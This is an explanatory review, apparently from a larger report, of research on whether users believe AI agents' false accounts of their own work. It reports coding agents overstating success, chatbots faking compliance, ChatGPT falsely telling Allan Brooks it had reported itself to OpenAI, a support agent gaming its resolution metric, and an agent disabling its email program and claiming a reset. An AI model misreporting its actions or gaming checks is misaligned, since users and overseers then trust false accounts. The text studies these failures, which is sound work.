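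Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened at least one link still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People who open links may also differ from those who don't, which could explain part of the gap.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. One explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. So a visible reason for suspicion helps only a minority of people.

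When an AI reports on its own work, the equivalent of a source would be a link to the sent email or the test log. No known experiment has tested whether such links help people catch false reports. The links in Kim and colleagues' study led to real and mostly accurate pages, whereas an agent that faked a download could link to the fake file.

### Where skill matters most

The gap between skilled and unskilled users is probably widest when the evidence is available but hard to interpret. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of hidden defects that beginners fixed. Yet the beginners were not proportionately less confident, so they would not have known to ask for help. Claims about tests, database changes and security fixes are likely to produce the same pattern.

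The gap between skilled and unskilled users narrows again when errors are very subtle. When only one person in 12 notices a defect, skill can't be much protection. Skill should also matter little for very obvious errors, since almost anyone can see whether a page has changed or a cart holds the right number of items. Users who miss these errors usually didn't look.

A novice can open a sent folder as easily as a programmer can. When an AI falsely claims to have sent an email, the difference between them therefore depends more on whether they think to check than on whether they can. Knowing how agents fail might matter more here than technical skill, though none of these experiments tested this.

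A programmer and a novice are about equally able to judge an AI's claim to have done something the user can't see, such as ChatGPT's claim to have alerted OpenAI, unless one of them knows the product better. Every experiment described here gave participants some way to discover the error, so none measured how many people would believe this kind of claim.

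## Logs of real conversations and coding sessions

In most of the experiments, the researchers knew which answers were wrong because they had chosen or planted them. With logs of real use, researchers have to work out which of the AI's claims were false, or rely on users' complaints, which leaves out the false claims that users believed. But the people in the logs were mostly doing their own work, so they had more to lose than someone paid to judge an answer.

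### False claims in coding agents' reports

Yang and colleagues provide the best estimate of how often coding agents misreport their work. They randomly chose 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. They took one work report from each session where they could and compared its claims with the agent's earlier actions.

Of the 435 reports within the study's scope, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful (false or unsupported) claim: 62 contained one, 43 two, and 57 three or more. Yang and colleagues tested an automated detector on most of these reports, and its published accuracy figures imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. That may be too few to make a developer suspicious of the rest.

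Yang and colleagues studied what agents get wrong by sorting 339 claims into four categories. These came from a separate set of cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "All changes are in place", but the page still used the old text boxes |
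| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent listed seven places where it had updated a tooltip, but one of them still had none |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for an audio fault without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was "already on" a pull request that had closed before the fix existed |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem.

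Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. Much more often, the agent had done real work but overstated what it had achieved. The figure for misstated actions may be low partly because users can't easily notice some of them, such as a claim to have run a test that never ran.

### How one false claim came to light

In one session, a developer's program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create them and reported that this "ensures tables exist" before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. After the developer objected, the agent reread its code and found that the code discarded every instruction for creating the tables, because each block began with a comment.

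The agent did change the code, and the report contained no sign of the fault. An expert might have found it by reading the code, but even a novice could have exposed it by restarting the server.

Users can miss other false claims even when they test the agent's work. One agent raised the default limit on a list of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding rated high or critical. But the page still requested only 100 results, so a user who refreshed it would have seen a long list and could easily have thought it was complete.

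After a user objected, it took an average of 4.29 more user turns to deal with the problem. The median was three, so a minority of long disputes raised the average. The agent's responses and commands took an average of 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57. These figures exclude the time users spent reading and thinking about the replies, so the total time was longer.

### How many false claims go unchallenged?

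The 339 claims cannot show how many false claims users believed, because a claim entered the collection only if a user objected to it and the agent admitted the error. If an agent insisted that it was right and the user gave in, the case would be missing.

Data from Tang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what is missing. In 20,574 coding sessions, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and 22.58% of these involved an inaccurate self-report. Their data included 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues began their search for cases with 1,221 of the self-report episodes. If these are all the self-report episodes from SWE-chat, developers objected to a false self-report about 0.21 times per session. The share of unfaithful reports that drew an objection is then roughly

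share challenged = objections per session ÷ (reports per session × share of reports that are unfaithful)

The published figures do not include the number of reports per session, so the answer depends on what one assumes.

| Reports per session | Unfaithful reports challenged | Unfaithful reports unchallenged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 43% |
| 3 | 19% | 81% |
| 5 | 11% | 89% |

Developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent a median of five messages per session, so the agent probably reported on its work several times in a typical session. If so, developers did not challenge most of its unfaithful reports.

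This estimate could be much too high or much too low. Yang and colleagues warn that their 37.24% applies only to the reports they sampled. Tang and colleagues discarded nearly half of the episodes they first identified, and some of those may have been genuine objections. On the other hand, Yang and colleagues excluded the sessions they had used to develop their method from their sample. These probably included many in which a user had objected, so the share of unfaithful reports may be higher across all sessions than in the sample.

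Even a good estimate of how many reports developers leave unchallenged would not measure how many they believe. A developer may doubt a report but fix the code herself without saying so, leave the report unread, or think the error too small to mention. If she abandons the work, SWE-chat may contain no record of the session.

A user who objects to a report may have believed it at first. The developer who restarted the server, for example, may well have believed the agent until the errors came back. Collections of complaints therefore include some people who believed a false claim for a few minutes, but they omit people who never found out that the claim was false.

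How people work with an agent may also affect what they notice. Tang and colleagues found about 13 problems per 100 user messages when developers used an agent inside a code editor, and about 5 per 100 when they used one from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger tasks. Command-line agents may have made fewer mistakes, or developers may have noticed fewer because they saw less of the work. Inaccurate self-reports made up 26.66% of the problems at the command line, compared with 20.36% in editors.

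That share also grew between February 2025 and April 2026, while problems of all kinds became less frequent. But the growth was not statistically significant within any one type of tool, so the move towards command-line agents may explain part of it.

Unnoticed false claims would distort any comparison of user groups based on complaints. Suppose beginners and experts each receive 100 false reports, and beginners object to 10 while experts object to 40. Judged by complaints alone, experts' agents would seem to make four times as many false reports, even though the only difference is that beginners were misled more often.

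### Programming chats in which users assumed too much

Researchers can also use logs to learn what users think an AI can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied chats from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations recorded between April 2023 and May 2024. People could use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models for free if they agreed to share their chats. The chatbot could only read and write text and could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, so the researchers did not need an execution record to recognise claims to have done these things as false.

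Researchers used a language model to search 11,429 English-language chats involving the programming language Python for signs that a user had assumed an ability the chatbot lacked. They reviewed the likely cases by hand and confirmed 450. In 221 of them, the user expected the chatbot to read a web page or other online source. Users also treated it as a calculator (85), asked it to run code (84) or wanted a picture or other non-text output (62).

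The chatbot sometimes refused and sometimes answered with a warning. In other cases, it replied as if it had done what the user asked, which O'Brien and colleagues call "fabricated compliance". It told one user that it had tested its code "against another website". Another user asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one.

Only a minority of users got a clear correction. The chatbot explicitly stated that it lacked an ability in 25.3% of the conversations about online sources, 25.9% of those about calculations and 35.7% of those about running code. Not all of the remaining conversations were fabrications, because some contained a milder warning, and O'Brien and colleagues counted corrections by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which would miss others.

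When users asked for pictures, the chatbot typically replied that it could not make them. Among the tasks that users commonly but wrongly thought it could do, it was least likely to refuse explicitly on those where it could most easily fake compliance, and where users were therefore least likely to notice its limits.

Some users did notice. When the chatbot's summary of an article got the subject wrong, one replied, "what are you talking about?" Another, playing a chess-like game, had asked the chatbot to choose its moves by calling a random function. The chatbot reported several numbers as if it had done so. The user, who evidently knew something about how such functions work, asked whether it had made them up, and it replied that the numbers were "purely hypothetical examples".

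Users who repeated a request in a later conversation may still have been mistaken about what the chatbot could do. O'Brien and colleagues treated each internet address as one user. Of the 144 users who expected the chatbot to read an online source, 26 (18%) did so in more than one conversation, as did 7 of the 70 (10%) who expected it to run code. None of the 62 who asked for non-text output did so in a second conversation.

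This pattern is expected if users believed the chatbot's invented summaries, since they would notice a missing picture but could mistake an invented summary for a real one. But people who wanted pictures may just have stopped using the chatbot. Some of those who asked again about web pages may also have received a refusal the first time and hoped for a different response.

Assuming that a chatbot can do something is also different from believing its claim to have done it. Some users may have been testing what it could do. Others may have pasted in a homework question without considering which parts the chatbot could handle, since 79 of the 450 conversations showed signs of coursework.

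The chats are also old. Many chatbots can now search the web and run code, so the same requests would often be reasonable today, but a user still needs to know whether the chatbot opened the page this time.

### People harmed by chatbots

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, according to the users or their families. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief in supernatural powers or in a scientific breakthrough. The researchers had a language model label the 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, including the chatbot misrepresenting its own abilities.

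The model applied this label to 83,342 messages. On average, it labelled 36.7% of the chatbot messages in a participant's log, and every participant had received at least five labelled messages. This rate is probably much too high, because when human raters checked 14 of the labelled messages, a majority agreed with the label on only five. If the same proportion held for all the labelled messages, the average would be about 13%, though with such a small check it could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 22%. The human raters also often disagreed with each other.

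Besides false self-reports, the label also covers overstated certainty, promises the chatbot could not keep (such as keeping information private), and role-play in which it describes physical contact. The figure therefore does not measure how often chatbots made claims like the one to Allan Brooks about escalating his conversation.

These users evidently believed much of what the chatbots told them, but the labels don't link particular claims to particular beliefs, and one message suggests why that is difficult. The user told the chatbot that it had access "to all of it", complained that it sometimes said so and sometimes denied it, and added, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore." The contradiction had made this user doubt what the chatbot said, but the user still believed it had access.

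The chatbot was also about 1.3 times as likely as usual to misrepresent its abilities in the few messages after a user treated it as a person. If this is right, people who see a chatbot as a person may hear more false claims about its abilities, as well as being more inclined to believe them. But the result depends on the same unreliable label, and the chatbot's earlier claims may have led users to see it as a person.

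Neither Yang and colleagues' collection nor Moore and colleagues' can show what proportion of ordinary users believe a false claim, because both come from unusual users. The developers in Yang and colleagues' cases had caught an agent in a false claim, usually in the same session. Moore and colleagues' participants had believed a chatbot long enough to suffer for it, and most had then realised that something was wrong. Someone who still believed the chatbot would have had no reason to volunteer, though a relative might have done so for them.

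### New and experienced users of Claude Code

New users of Claude Code let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience, according to Anthropic figures reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier.

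Experienced users therefore seem to approve fewer individual steps and intervene when something looks wrong. They may be better at spotting mistakes, but they may also give the agent longer tasks, which offer more chances to interrupt. Interrupting an agent while it works also differs from judging its report after it has stopped.

Users may approve a step without reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

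The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check. Still, the decline suggests that even technical people pay less attention after a long run of harmless requests. Many accurate work reports in a row could have the same effect, although no one has tested this.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. They may think harder about a plan because it sets the direction of the work. A work report usually comes with no request for a decision, so it may get less scrutiny than either kind of request. Work reports may also matter more now, because the automated check became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team subscriptions in August 2026, so users see fewer of the agent's actions as they happen.

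Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares users by their knowledge of the task rather than their experience with the product. It covers about 400,000 sessions. Claude, the company's model, rated the user's expertise in each session from the transcript.

| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per request | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Agent's output per request | 600 words | 3,200 words (experts) |
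| Sessions with "verified success" | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Troubled sessions abandoned | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

Claude rated users' expertise partly on whether they tended to correct the agent, so a user who believed a false report would seem less expert for that reason. The higher success rate among experts therefore doesn't establish that they succeed because they catch more of the agent's false claims.

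Users who believe false reports could also distort the measure of success. The evidence for "verified success" could include passing tests or saved code, but also the user's own statement that the work had succeeded. A user who believes a false "Done" and thanks the agent could therefore help get a failed session counted as a success. Anthropic raises a similar concern about managers, who had a slightly higher success rate than software engineers, perhaps because they are more likely to say when they have got what they wanted. If novices believe more false reports than experts do, the real gap in success between the two groups could be wider than the published one.

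### Who is missing from the logs

Most of these studies leave out many users who write in languages other than English. About half of the prompts in WildChat are in English, but O'Brien and colleagues used only chats tagged as English, then removed another 126 that contained other languages. Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in other languages and kept 19 in English. Tang and colleagues included sessions in Chinese and Japanese but did not compare languages. Their data could in principle show whether developers writing in Japanese object to false reports less often than those writing in English, but that comparison would also be distorted because developers who believe a false report don't object to it.

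The researchers also know little about who the users were. WildChat's users are anonymous. Only four of Moore and colleagues' participants gave their age and gender, and all four were between 30 and 55. Anthropic estimated expertise and occupation from what people typed, and could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions. The coding logs studied by Tang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues come from developers who chose to publish their work and are probably more technical than most people now using agents.

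The least technical users may not appear in any of these collections. Suppose a retired man asks an agent to cancel a subscription, reads that it has been cancelled, and closes the window. He has no code to publish and no reason to object. If the agent never cancelled it, he may find out from a bank statement a month later and complain to the company that charged him.

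## Surveys and reported cases

Logs of AI use cover only users whose conversations reached researchers. Polls can also reach people who never publish or complain about anything, and a journalist can follow one person's story for months. But no known poll has asked people whether they would believe an AI's account of its own actions. Pollsters have instead asked how people think chatbots work, whether they know that AI makes things up, and how much they use it.

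### How people think chatbots work

Most Americans have the wrong idea of what a chatbot does when it answers a question. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and published the full data, which Punya Mishra analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). Nearly half (45%) thought the chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% chose the right answer, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. The other 6% believed a human in the background writes each reply. Regular users did no better than the rest, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database.

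Mishra suggests that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust its answers too much. How they would react to its claims about its own actions is less clear. They might find it odd if the chatbot said it had sent an email, since a database can't do that. Someone who thinks the chatbot follows a script might believe a message like "I've escalated this conversation", because companies usually write scripts to tell customers what will really happen. The 6% who think a human is typing would have the best reason to believe it, since they think an employee is already reading the conversation. But some of that 6% were probably guessing, as 5% of the sample answered that chatbots mainly play video games.

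The right answer, that a language model predicts words, would not protect users from most false self-reports, because it does not tell them whether the model ran a test. Many chatbots can now search the web, so the idea that they look things up is no longer entirely wrong.

People who believe an AI uses a database don't necessarily trust its answers. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, and only 25.6% agreed that generative AI can distinguish what is true from what is false. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that trust in AI remained low. So the 45% figure is evidence of a common misunderstanding, but it doesn't measure how many people are easy to deceive.

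### Knowing that AI makes things up

Using chatbots does not seem to teach people that chatbots make things up. In the Searchlight poll, 51% knew what it means for an AI to "hallucinate". Another 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. Among chatbot users, 49% answered correctly, compared with 52% of non-users. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups, so this gap could easily be chance. But if experience taught people much about fabrication, users should have scored well above non-users.

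One possible reason is that some people avoid chatbots because they know about the errors. In a later Pew Research Center survey, most non-users gave possible inaccuracy as a reason for not using them. Users could be learning from experience while the best-informed sceptics stay away, which would leave the two groups about level.

Mishra reports, without giving figures, that college graduates knew more about hallucination than people without degrees, and that white-collar workers knew more than blue-collar and service workers. These differences suggest that less educated users start with less reason to doubt an AI, but not that these users believe more of its false reports.

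The question also tested whether people knew a piece of jargon. Only 39.7% of Eom and colleagues' sample agreed that they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating, but far more knew that AI can be wrong.

| Statement | Right response | Neither agreed nor disagreed | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even a definitive answer might be wrong (true) | 74.4% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| An AI connected to the internet never makes things up (false) | 67.6% | 23.7% | 8.6% |
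| AI may give a wrong answer about a fact (true) | 65.6% | 25.2% | 9.3% |
| With a well-written prompt, AI always tells the truth (false) | 50.9% | 31.1% | 18.0% |
| AI makes things up only when someone uses it in a bad way (false) | 48.7% | 36.4% | 14.9% |

People who agree with every statement would have got only the true ones right. That habit can't explain the whole pattern, because two thirds of the sample rejected the false statement about the internet.

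The last two rows matter most for an AI's reports on its own work. About half of the sample did not reject the idea that a good prompt guarantees the truth. A user who believes this might doubt an answer to a careless question but trust a report on a job they had described carefully. However, all five statements concern answers, and someone can know that a chatbot gets dates wrong without considering that its claim "I sent the email" might be false.

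In the sample, 53.3% said that an AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real. This figure leaves out anyone who received such an answer and never found out it was wrong.

### Who uses chatbots

About half of American adults (49%) use chatbots, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Pew's February 2026 survey of 5,119 people. The table adds figures on ChatGPT from Pew's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT*.

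| Age | Use any chatbot | Have heard nothing about chatbots | Used ChatGPT, 2025 | Use ChatGPT, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 5% | 58% | 61% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 7% | 41% | 55% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 11% | 25% | 37% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 30% | 10% | 19% |

In Pew's surveys, ChatGPT use almost doubled in a year among people aged 65 and over, while it hardly changed among those under 30. Pew changed the wording of its question in 2026, which may account for some of the rise. If most of the rise is real, a large share of older users are beginners, which would make it even harder to separate the effects of age and experience.

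People aged 65 and over make up a little under a quarter of American adults, so on these figures they are about one in nine chatbot users. Roughly half of all American adults use chatbots, so that is still a large number of people.

Gottfried and colleagues also found that about three in ten adults under 30 were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot, compared with 6% of those 65 and over. Most of this difference comes from older people not using chatbots at all. Among users, the figures work out to roughly 45% and 26%. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the earlier experiments.

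Pew's tables break down chatbot use by income but not by education. Use rises from 41% of people with lower incomes to 66% of those with upper incomes. If less educated people also use chatbots less, they may currently receive fewer false reports in total, even if they believe a larger share of them. That protection would shrink as more of them start using chatbots.

Most of these people are not programmers. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 1,032 AI users, 80% had used an AI service to look up information or recommendations, but only 37% had used one for technical work, which included programming, mathematics and data analysis. Agents are also unfamiliar to the public. When Pew asked adults what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 0.5% named agents. Many people may therefore read their first report from an agent without knowing that agents can misreport their work.

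### Complaints about agents on Reddit

People who already use agents often complain about false reports. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated between January 2025 and June 2026. They used a language model to search the posts for cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

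In 679 of these failures (10.3%), the agent misreported its own actions. This was the fourth most common of the 23 kinds of failure the researchers identified, after continuing without making progress, ignoring an explicit instruction and departing from the expected course of action. Another 204 cases (3.1%) involved a false statement about the agent's tools. In some of these, the agent understated what it could do. For example, one agent told a user that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail.

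Other kinds of failure can also involve a false report. One user described a company that judged its AI customer-support agent by how quickly it resolved requests. The agent learned to mark requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. The researchers classed this as gaming a target rather than misreporting, but a manager who read the list of requests, perhaps without ever having used the agent, would still get a false account of its work.

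Mittal and colleagues tested how well complaints on Reddit reflect experience by asking 73 users of agents which failures they had experienced. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the ranking in the users' answers (0.03). The language model was nearly always right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

Reddit also gives a narrow view of who has these problems. The largest communities were about coding or running AI models on one's own computer. The researchers looked for groups devoted to research, writing and office work, but found only ones with fewer than 100 members and little activity. They also removed non-English posts.

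### What experienced users expect to notice

The same 73 people also each read five short scenarios based on real Reddit posts and rated, on scales of 1 to 5, how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, those rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Mittal and colleagues list misreported actions among the failures that were both serious and hard to notice.

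Participants read scenarios that described each failure and judged how easily they would have spotted it, but they were not tested on whether they would. Already knowing that something had gone wrong probably made the failures seem easier to notice than they would be in practice.

Participants who had experienced a failure rated it about half a point easier to notice than participants who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people can say they received a false work report only if they noticed it was false, so the "experienced" group would consist of people who notice false reports even if experience had taught them nothing.

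False statements about an agent's tools received one of the lowest average seriousness ratings, 1.83 out of 5. For an engineer, an agent's claim to have a tool it lacks may be a small annoyance that ends when the next command fails. The same claim can matter much more to someone relying on that tool to get help.

The survey's results describe what technical users expect to notice. About 45% of the participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research. Some 60% had a master's, professional or doctoral degree, and only 3%, or about two people, were over 55. The researchers recruited frequent users because participants had to understand the failures. About nine participants worked in customer solutions or management, and each person rated only five of the 23 failures, so each failure would have received an average of about two ratings from this group.

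At the start of the study, the researchers asked the 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had let them down, and only 36 described a specific failure. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, but when participants read a scenario about it, 13 of 16 recognised it from experience. A survey that asks people whether an AI has ever lied to them about its work would therefore probably miss many cases that they would remember if they saw an example.

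### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case of an AI giving someone false reports about itself over several weeks is that of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced he had made a mathematical discovery. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes him as a recruiter for construction companies who had dropped out of high school and had no training in computer science. He had used ChatGPT for years to write emails, find recipes and talk through his feelings after his marriage ended, and he had come to trust it.

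On 6 May 2025, after watching a video about pi with his eight-year-old son, Brooks asked ChatGPT some questions about the number. It praised his remarks and encouraged him to develop them into a theory. Within days it told him that the two of them had tested the theory against real benchmarks and broken modern cryptography, and it later said that it had decoded a radio pattern from deep space. Brooks contacted security agencies in Canada and the United States to warn them.

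Some of the work was real, which made the false parts harder to recognise. ChatGPT gave Brooks computer code, which he ran for hours. Milton writes that Brooks had no idea what it was doing. A programmer could have read the code and seen whether it tested anything, but Brooks may have taken the fact that it ran as evidence.

Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional, and on 13 May he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, which it denied. He sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic, and wrote to dozens of experts, almost none of whom replied. Levine's theory that people believe by default until something makes them suspicious explains only part of his case, because Brooks was suspicious for much of the three weeks but learned little from the checks he could make.

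Brooks made one of those checks by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. His first attempt made things worse, because his questions assumed that the theory might be right. Gemini replied that if it worked, he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May, knowing no more mathematics than before, he described the situation neutrally and asked how likely it was that such a discovery was wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to zero and told him that the benchmark tests had not happened either. Brooks spent half an hour pasting each chatbot's replies into the other until ChatGPT admitted that it had made everything up.

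Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI, and it replied with a series of new false claims. According to Nolan, it told him that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". "Prove to me you're self reporting," Brooks wrote, in a message quoted by Futurism. ChatGPT answered that the conversation had automatically set off a critical alert inside OpenAI's systems, according to another Futurism article. It also told him that "Someone real is reviewing this", Milton reports.

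It isn't clear whether Brooks believed these last claims. He asked for proof and sent OpenAI his own complaint, which Milton describes as hedging his bets. He had believed the earlier claims about tests and codes, because he acted on them. But when ChatGPT claimed to have reported itself, he had just discovered that it had been misleading him for weeks. His case is therefore stronger evidence that people believe an AI's claims about checks it never ran than about powers it doesn't have, although journalists have given more attention to the powers.

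Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. The company told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the product responds to people in distress. Newer models may be less likely to make such claims, but nobody has published how often they do.

### Other people in Brooks's support group

After his experience, Brooks helped build a support group called the Human Line, which had more than 200 members by January 2026. One of the two members Milton describes is Joe Alary, a man in his fifties from suburban Toronto, who spent five months and more than $25,000 trying to build an AI companion. He hired programmers in the United States to make its interface. When he sent them his work, they saw that it was only meaningless pseudo-code in a file he had overwritten every day. Milton doesn't describe what the chatbot had told Alary about his progress,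 so this may not have been a false self-report. But the case clearly shows how technical skill can make checking easy, since the programmers quickly saw what Alary had missed for months.

Tom Millar, a 54-year-old former correctional officer from northern Ontario, first used ChatGPT for help with a workers' compensation claim. He was grateful for the help, and when ChatGPT later called him a visionary physicist, he was confident it was right. Milton mentions a paper by British researchers who argue that such episodes tend to begin with help on ordinary tasks, which builds trust. AI agents could build trust in the same way.

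Brooks, Alary and Millar are all men in their fifties, and Milton adds that many of the women in their support group joined to get help for a man. This is weak evidence that middle-aged men are the most at risk, because a journalist chose the three men from a group that people often join after hearing about someone like themselves. Their stories also concern delusions, which affect few users.

Estimates of the number of such cases also vary widely. Nolan reported in October 2025 that researchers knew of at least 17 people who had fallen into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. Three months later, the support group alone had more than ten times as many members. Some of those members were relatives, and the researchers may have counted only cases that had appeared in the press. Calculating a rate from either figure would require knowing how many people went through something similar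 and told nobody.

### Misled experts

The reported cases also include people who know a lot about AI. The TechRadar editor who waited overnight for ChatGPT to finish a spreadsheet covers AI for a living. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, read Brooks's conversation afterwards, without being in distress or under any pressure to decide. But he told Nolan that ChatGPT was "so convincing and so adamant" about having reported itself that he doubted what he knew.

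These cases show that experts can be misled, but not that they are as easy to mislead as other people, because experts' mistakes are more likely to become public. An editor who wastes a day can write an article about it, and a former OpenAI researcher can discuss his doubts in an interview. Someone who waits a week for a chatbot to finish a family history may just give up without publicizing it. Even if such users were a hundred times as likely as editors to believe a false claim, published cases might include more editors.

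Adler suggested to Nolan one reason a non-expert might believe that ChatGPT had reported a conversation. He thinks people broadly understand that AI makes mistakes but still hope that humans are watching the system and catching the worst cases. A user with this hope could doubt everything a chatbot tells her about the world and still believe that it has reported her conversation. General warnings that AI can be wrong would not correct that belief, because it is about whether the company has people watching.

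Adler could also do more about his doubts than Brooks could. OpenAI gave Adler a clear answer, while Brooks got several automatic responses, a sympathetic email from support staff and, according to Adler, advice on changing ChatGPT's personalisation settings.

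## Whether expert-run honesty evaluations understate the harm

An honesty evaluation measures how often a model says things that are false or that it has reason to think false. Experts design these tests, and ordinary users rarely take part, so a model could score well and still mislead many less technical people. The agents these people use might make false reports more often than the tests suggest. Or the measured rate might be right, but these users might believe more of the false reports than experts would, which a rate of false statements doesn't capture.

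### How researchers run the tests

One approach is to give an agent a task it cannot complete and see whether it admits this. Guo and colleagues tested 11 models this way on 200 tasks. Language models drafted the tasks from templates, and the researchers then removed any wording that explicitly pressured the agent or warned it against making things up. Nobody played the user after the first request. Another model, GPT-5, judged the agent's final reply alongside the task and the document involved. It didn't need the execution record because the researchers had already made the task impossible by breaking a tool or withholding necessary information.

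| What went wrong | Average share of agents' replies that hid it | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The agent could open only a similarly named file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| The agent had no download tool | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The document did not exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

When the document did not exist, agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the original in 45% of cases. All 11 models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do much better on similar tests.

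In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants on errands that a non-technical person might hand over, such as booking a restaurant or writing to a landlord. They work for Wajo, which sells one of the assistants they tested. They built imitation businesses and mailboxes and had a language model play the user. After each run, they checked what the businesses and mailboxes had received, then read the record of the assistant's steps, and used AI judges only for the remaining questions.

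Eight of the tasks tested for false or unsourced claims, such as reporting an order the assistant never placed. Claude Opus 5.5 made such claims in 4 of 22 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 22 and OpenClaw in 4 of 23. Wajo's assistant made none in 20 runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 14%. The category also includes invented facts about people, so some of these claims were not about the assistant's own actions.

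In *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, all twenty users were AI researchers. For two weeks in February 2026, they tried to break a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and could run any command on their own machines. One researcher told an agent a secret and then asked it to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After she pressed it, it disabled its own email program and reported "Email account RESET completed", without properly checking that the secret was gone. In several other cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. The study aimed to show that such failures can happen, so it doesn't estimate how often they do.

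### What the AI companies measure

AI companies publish their own test results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. In April 2025, Transluce, an outside research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool to run it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test that counts misleading statements agents make in their final replies about completed actions, checks, available tools or background work. GPT-5.6 Sol made them four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model gets a task that needs a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final replies and GPT-6 Astra in 1.6%.

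Anthropic has reported similar improvements. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers how honestly a model summarises its coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) gives the rate of dishonest summaries as 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model made something up in 15.2% of replies to requests beyond its abilities, compared with 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often invented the output of a command or database they couldn't use.

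A model can score well on a test without being reliably honest in ordinary use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes another part of the June system card, in which Anthropic examined 886 sessions of its own day-to-day use of Mythos 5. The model sometimes skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

### Do any of the tests measure belief?
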